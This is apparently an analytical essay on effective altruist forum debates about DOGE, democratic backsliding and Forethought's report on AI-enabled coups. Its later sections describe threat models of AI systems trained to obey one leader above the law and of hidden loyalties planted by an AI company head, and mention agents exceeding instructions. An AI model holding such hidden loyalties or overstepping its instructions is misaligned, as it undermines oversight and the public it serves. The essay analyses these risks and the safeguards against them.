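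The blindspot post's author answered that getting a message to Musk might have been reasonable if someone had foreseen the cuts, and that contingency plans might have saved more of PEPFAR, the American programme that pays for HIV treatment abroad. Before the election, after an hour or two of research, the author had predicted that aid would be about $16 billion higher over a full term under Harris than under Trump. But the author had not predicted DOGE, and did not think advance warning would have given anyone great leverage.

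By late 2025, people who wanted to help from inside the government and people who wanted to change it from outside were getting incompatible advice. Zach Stein-Perlman (2025), in *Considerations around career costs of political donations*, warned that donating to the other party could make some government jobs hard to get, even for someone who agreed with the administration. Ozy recommended donating to candidates, nearly all of them Democrats, but advised anyone able to take a post under Trump not to donate, to save enough to be able to resign, and probably to take the job, provided it would not help Trump overthrow democracy. Ozy's model was Trump's first term, when aides and civil servants had frustrated his authoritarian impulses. That aim was more defensive than the DOGE proposal's, and it did not depend on persuading Trump of anything.

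### From intervention to preparation

"Are US EAs prepared for democratic backsliding?", an anonymous post apparently from early 2025, asked how effective altruism would cope if US democracy continued to decline. Its author withheld their name because criticizing Trump might one day harm them professionally. They expected AI magnates to use state pressure against safety campaigners, and thought opponents might brand work on foreign aid and animal welfare as "woke". They also feared that effective altruists would quietly drop global health to protect their influence over AI policy. They argued that staying silent would not save the movement, because without democracy it would have little room to campaign.

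"How To Safeguard Democracy", which Evelyn H. published on 24 February 2026, gave a narrower answer to the question of neglectedness: many groups defend democracy, but few use political science to decide what to do. She thought effective altruists could fill that gap, and pointed to Power for Democracies, a research organisation that had recently published its first three charity recommendations. She wanted the movement to defend basic rights while staying open to people of different politics. A commenter complained that she had largely ignored threats from respectable centre-left governments. Evelyn H. agreed that some of their measures could harm democracy, but not that all such measures were undemocratic.

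Five days later, Alex_Z, who runs a landscaping firm in Toronto, asked why anti-fascism was not a bigger topic on the forum or at EA Global, the movement's main conference series. The post received 167 points in readers' votes, compared with 48 for Sanjay's. Alex_Z argued that authoritarianism arrives gradually, so people who wait for certainty will act too late, and proposed that each reader decide in advance what specific event would make them change their priorities. This gets around the problem with the 2024 bet, because a person can choose warning signs that come well before a rigged election.

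One commenter, who had helped organise a separate democracy event alongside the San Francisco conference, attributed the silence to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs EA Global. The commenter said it had refused to allow talks or events on the subject, citing its status as a tax-exempt charity. American law bars such charities from election campaigns but lets them discuss policy, so the commenter suspected that the organisation feared angering the administration. They later reported that a staff member who had not set the policy put it down to "scrambling rather than strategy". The commenter proposed that other organisations take the political risks instead, and warned readers against using the movement's public statements to judge how worried its members were.

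## From March 2025: does DOGE foreshadow AI-enabled concentration of power?

In February 2025, forum users mostly discussed DOGE in relation to payment systems and American democracy. It became part of an argument about AI when a commenter mentioned it under "Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking", a post by Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI. The post, apparently from March 2025, is the transcript of a talk Ngo gave at an effective altruism conference in Boston before the 2024 election, so he did not mention DOGE himself.

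### Anarchy or concentrated power

Ngo thought two trends were shaping politics: technology was giving talented people far more influence than before, and bureaucracy kept growing. He used these trends to explain why people who worry about AI disagree with each other.

Those who dislike the first trend fear that AI will let a few terrorists or companies do enormous damage, for example with biological weapons, so they want central control. Ngo described this as seeing AI risk as anarchy, and associated it with Democrats and East Coast elites. Those who dislike the growth of bureaucracy fear that a few officials, countries or companies will control powerful AI, so they want to spread it widely. Ngo associated this view with Republicans and West Coast elites, and called it "the Elon Musk angle on AI risk". He leaned towards it but thought both sides had a point, and he wanted AI rules with checks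 and balances like those in the US Constitution.

One commenter, apparently David Mathers, thought the left could easily come to fear concentrated power too, since it already distrusted big technology companies. The commenter noted that some left-wing critics saw DOGE as the start of Musk's attempt to take personal control of much of the federal bureaucracy, through "the boring bits" that move money. The commenter thought people were right to doubt that Musk would choose to decentralise power rather than accumulate it.

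Ngo agreed that the left worried about corporate power, but argued that government insiders find it hard to oppose the growth of state power. He added that he was not defending the administration. He found it very unclear whether it was opposing state power, seizing it, or "just flailing".

DOGE doesn't fit Ngo's division well, because he had put dislike of bureaucracy and fear of concentrated power on the same side. Career officials are one of the groups that share power, as Schneier and Sanders had argued in February. A president who removes them can shrink the government and still gain more control over what is left.

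In *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, the political scientist Henry Farrell distinguishes DOGE's supporters from reformers who want to free officials from red tape so that they can respond better to the public. DOGE's supporters, in his account, wanted officials to respond mainly to the people at the top. Farrell also argues that speculation about AGI helped inspire DOGE. Someone who thinks officials exist to carry out the leader's programme, and that machines will soon do this as well as they do, can easily conclude that machines should replace them. Farrell accepts that there were many other causes, and his essay offers no direct evidence of what DOGE's leaders had read or believed.

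Another of Ngo's readers observed that AI does not have to be transformative to concentrate power, because it can take people's jobs by being cheaper, even if it does the work worse. Salvaggio had made a similar argument about civil servants. Effective altruists next developed a theory about much stronger AI.

### The theory of AI-enabled coups

On 15 April 2025 the research organisation Forethought published *AI-Enabled Coups*, a long report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They start from the fact that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI that outperformed the best human experts could remove this dependence. A leader might replace people with AI systems that obey only the leader, someone might build AI with hidden loyalties, or a few people might keep the strongest AI for themselves. They wrote that all of these dangers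 required AI much more advanced than existed at the time.

Neither the report's main text nor 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* names DOGE or Musk. The latter, a profile that the careers organisation updated in December 2025, ranks the problem among the world's most pressing. Hadshar also wrote the profile, so it doesn't independently confirm the theory. It includes a story about a fictional company called Apex AI, with a note that the story isn't about any real-world actors. The comparison with DOGE that follows is mine.

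### AI workers loyal to one leader

Human staff are loyal only conditionally, but a developer could train an AI system to put one person's instructions first. Forethought describes a scenario in which a popular president announces that AI will work throughout the executive branch. The AI would give priority to presidential directives and only minimally check whether they are legal. Officials resign and the press protests, but the president replaces the staff anyway, and judges allow it under pressure.

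Leaders have ordinary reasons to want obedient staff, so the president in this scenario need not be planning a coup. It is also hard to decide what an AI system should do when a president and a court disagree about the law.

DOGE's work resembled the beginning of this story. Officials announced an AI-first strategy while pushing staff out, and the federal workforce shrank by about 300,000, according to the Fortune article *Judge* (Rogelberg, 2026). But AI did not take over the departed workers' jobs on a comparable scale. Sanders and Schneier (2025), who had given the February warning, looked back in September in *DOGE's Flops Shouldn't Spell Doom for AI In Government* and found little saving and few successful examples of automation. Farrell writes that DOGE often got very bad results when it applied language models and AI agents to open-ended tasks.

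The most ambitious plan was for DOGE to use an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" to eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. Sanders and Schneier thought AI was well suited to part of this work, such as finding outdated or redundant rules, and noted that people in Ireland had done a neutral revision of this kind without AI. They distrusted the American plan because its backers openly wanted deregulation and would not use the software as an impartial analyst. One of Ngo's commenters similarly worried that a government could rig AI policy advisers to provide "a veneer of rigorous justification" for whatever it wanted to do.

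If the tool had worked as planned, a few people writing its instructions would have made judgments that many agency lawyers normally make. This is close to what Schneier and Sanders had feared in February. But in September they were still describing something DOGE intended to do.

There is no public evidence that DOGE deployed an AI system trained to put Trump's or Musk's orders above the law. It relied on loyal people instead. *How many worked for DOGE?* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that government auditors counted at least 206 of them. The real number may be higher because many agencies withheld information.

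I think the most important difference between DOGE and Forethought's theory is what the small group can do. A few hundred people with the president's backing could help to close an aid agency and cancel contracts, because stopping the government's work takes far fewer people than doing it. Forethought's theory is about a small group that can also do the work, such as collecting taxes, watching opponents or fighting. DOGE did not show that AI could give anyone that ability.

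The cuts may even have made automation harder. Former officials, including Douglas O'Donnell, a former acting head of the tax agency, have warned that the cuts will do lasting damage to the government's ability to become more efficient through new technology. Salvaggio had expected the loss of staff to leave agencies dependent on whoever built their AI systems, which could still happen, but only if somebody builds systems that agencies can use.

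### AI with hidden loyalties

An AI system with a secret loyalty would act like a spy, appearing to serve its institution while working for someone else. Forethought considers the head of an AI company the person most likely to arrange this. In its scenario, the chief executive first replaces the company's engineers with obedient AI, then orders that AI to hide a loyalty in the next generation of systems. Those systems pass the loyalty on to later generations, some of which the army eventually uses.

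In experiments, researchers have already trained models to hide their aims. But Forethought judged in April 2025 that such deception was still basic and easy to detect, and that it would be very difficult to put a hidden loyalty into a prominent system without anyone noticing.

Musk was an unusual case for this theory because he ran an AI company while he held a government post. That might have given him an opportunity to build and install a secretly loyal system, but there is no evidence that xAI built one or that DOGE installed one.

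The evidence does show a more familiar problem with divided loyalty. *Watchdog puts new numbers on the size of DOGE* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that auditors could not verify that every DOGE employee had completed the required steps to avoid conflicts of interest. The government seems poorly prepared to check whose interests software serves if it cannot confirm whose interests 206 people were serving.

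Musk's roles in government and at an AI company also complicate the remedies. 80,000 Hours warns that stronger government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. Neither the government nor the company can be relied on to check the other when the same person has influence in both.

### Exclusive access to the strongest AI

The third danger Forethought describes is that a few people might have AI far better than everyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons. This could happen if rising costs left only one or two leading developers, or if AI began to improve itself and one company pulled ahead. Executives could then keep the best systems for themselves, or senior officials could demand sole access on grounds of national security.

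DOGE had unusual access to data, but there is no sign that it had better AI than other people. In early 2025 Musk told Fox News that government databases "don't talk to each other", which he called the biggest vulnerability for fraud, and he proposed reconciling them. Critics replied that combined records would be easier to steal and would give the government a new kind of power over citizens.

The clearest ruling came on 20 October 2026, when Judge Denise Cote found that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had broken the Privacy Act of 1974 by giving DOGE access to records on tens of millions of federal employees, retirees and job applicants. The records included medical files, background checks and bank details. Government lawyers said DOGE had needed them to modernise the workforce, but Rogelberg reports that earlier modernisation projects had not required such access and that the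 government never explained how the access related to the DOGE staff's duties.

Cote found violations of the law's limits on disclosing records between agencies and of its requirement that agencies keep records secure. *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* (Trujillo, 2026) reports that she found nothing in the record to support the claim that a modernisation agenda had prompted the access. Trujillo works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that sided with the plaintiffs, but he quotes the ruling directly. Cote left the remedy for later. *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (Federal News Network, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs still want the government to delete any copies that DOGE staff kept.

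Other cases are unfinished. A judge in Washington has let a proposed class action over federal employees' data go ahead, according to Law360's *DOGE Data-Privacy Suit Survives Reconsideration Bid*. DOGE also won a ruling in June 2025, when the Supreme Court let its staff use Social Security records while a lawsuit over the records continued.

The data matter to the theory because of a less dramatic danger that Forethought also describes. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use, because they lack the staff. Cheap AI workers could let officials enforce the law selectively against opponents or watch far more people, and combined personal records would help with both. This is the closest connection between what DOGE did and the theory, since DOGE did obtain the records. But Cote's ruling concerned the disclosure of the records and does not show that anyone used AI on them to target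 opponents.

### How DOGE ended

Musk left at the end of May 2025, about four months after DOGE began. DOGE shut down as a central organisation late that year and reached its official expiry date on 4 July 2026 (Williams, 2026, *DOGE's official July 4 expiration date leaves a lasting legacy*). Its website had gone offline in June, and the president's proposed budget gave it no money. The White House budget office said there would be no closing report on savings or job cuts (WTOP News, 2026, *DOGE won’t get a closing report detailing savings or workforce cuts*), so DOGE's claim to have saved $215 billion will not get a final official accounting.

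Reuters reported in November 2025 that some former DOGE staff had moved to other government posts, including at the health and state departments. Trujillo writes that by October 2026 many had left government and OPM had withdrawn their access to its databases.

This history is strong evidence against the fear that Musk would gain lasting personal control of the bureaucracy. It is weaker evidence against the LessWrong critic's claim that power was moving towards the president, because a president can keep the data and the vacant posts after DOGE has gone. Cote rejected the government's argument that DOGE's breakup had made the case before her moot. Of Ngo's three possibilities, "flailing" fairly describes DOGE's AI projects but not its pursuit of data, which was fast and largely successful.

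A similar team that tried an AI-first strategy now would also have much better tools. The AI of early 2025 could not replace most officials, but as of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they can work in large teams. They still make mistakes and sometimes exceed their instructions.

### What the forums predicted

In February 2025 the LessWrong critic did not expect the administration to defy court orders, at least for the time being. A commenter on Sanjay's EA Forum post also doubted that Trump would openly defy a court order.

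This prediction has mostly held up in DOGE's own cases. Government lawyers appealed, asked judges to pause rulings or argued that later events had made the lawsuit moot. The most serious alleged exception is that DOGE flouted a federal judge's orders to stop using Social Security data. The judge, who sits in Maryland, has allowed the plaintiffs to gather evidence on the allegation and refused to reverse that decision, according to Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says*. If the allegation is true, DOGE disobeyed a court without announcing it, which the prediction about open defiance did not cover.

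However, the prediction covered the whole administration, and the deportation cases fit it less well. In April 2025, Judge James Boasberg found probable cause to hold officials in contempt over flights to El Salvador. The officials denied breaking his order and appealed the finding. I think the prediction was partly right. The administration has generally contested orders in court, but judges have had good reason to question whether it always obeyed them.

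The prediction about elections was more accurate. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. Such a heavy defeat is hard to reconcile with the idea that Trump had already made elections meaningless, though his party could have interfered and still lost.

Courts had helped limit one possible form of interference. The Department of Homeland Security runs the SAVE system, which checks people's immigration and citizenship status, and a lower court had ruled against the government's expansion of it. In the D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), two of three appeals judges refused on 4 September to suspend that ruling. The privacy group EPIC explains in its press release *Appeals Court Rejects Trump Administration Effort to Reinstate SAVE Voter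 Purge Database* that the government therefore could not use the system for mass voter purges before the midterms.

The bet that forum users had discussed in November 2024 is harder to score. It compared the next election with three presidential ones, so the person who offered it may have meant 2028. The other side was worried mainly about later elections, so one good result in 2026 does not settle that worry either.

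Neither prediction tested Forethought's theory, because its conditions were not met. No president had replaced most officials or soldiers with AI, so people could still refuse orders, bring lawsuits and count votes. One objection 80,000 Hours lists to its own view is that voters, civil society and the press might keep power distributed by fighting to protect their share of it. The midterms and the unions' lawsuit over OPM's records give this objection some support, but only for a world where officials still need human cooperation.

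Courts also need time. Cote's final ruling on whether the access was lawful came 20 months after the unions sued, and by then many of the people with access had left. That delay would matter more if AI systems could search the same records and act on them within days.

Elections might continue but lose their importance, even without fraud. Hadshar gave an example in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. Parties use biased AI to help choose candidates who suit the technology companies, and people without jobs vote for whoever offers the most generous benefits. A small group decides foreign policy and investment behind the scenes. Hadshar also said she would not be very worried about extreme concentration of power if AI never advanced beyond its level at the time, so an honest election in 2026 is compatible with her view.

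That makes the theory difficult to disprove, which was also a complaint in the 2024 discussion of the bet. But people can learn something about it without waiting for a coup, by checking whether government AI systems refuse illegal orders from senior officials, whether agencies buy from several independent suppliers, and whether Congress can see how officials use the systems. Forethought recommends such safeguards, and whether each is in place would be better evidence about the danger than whether DOGE still exists.
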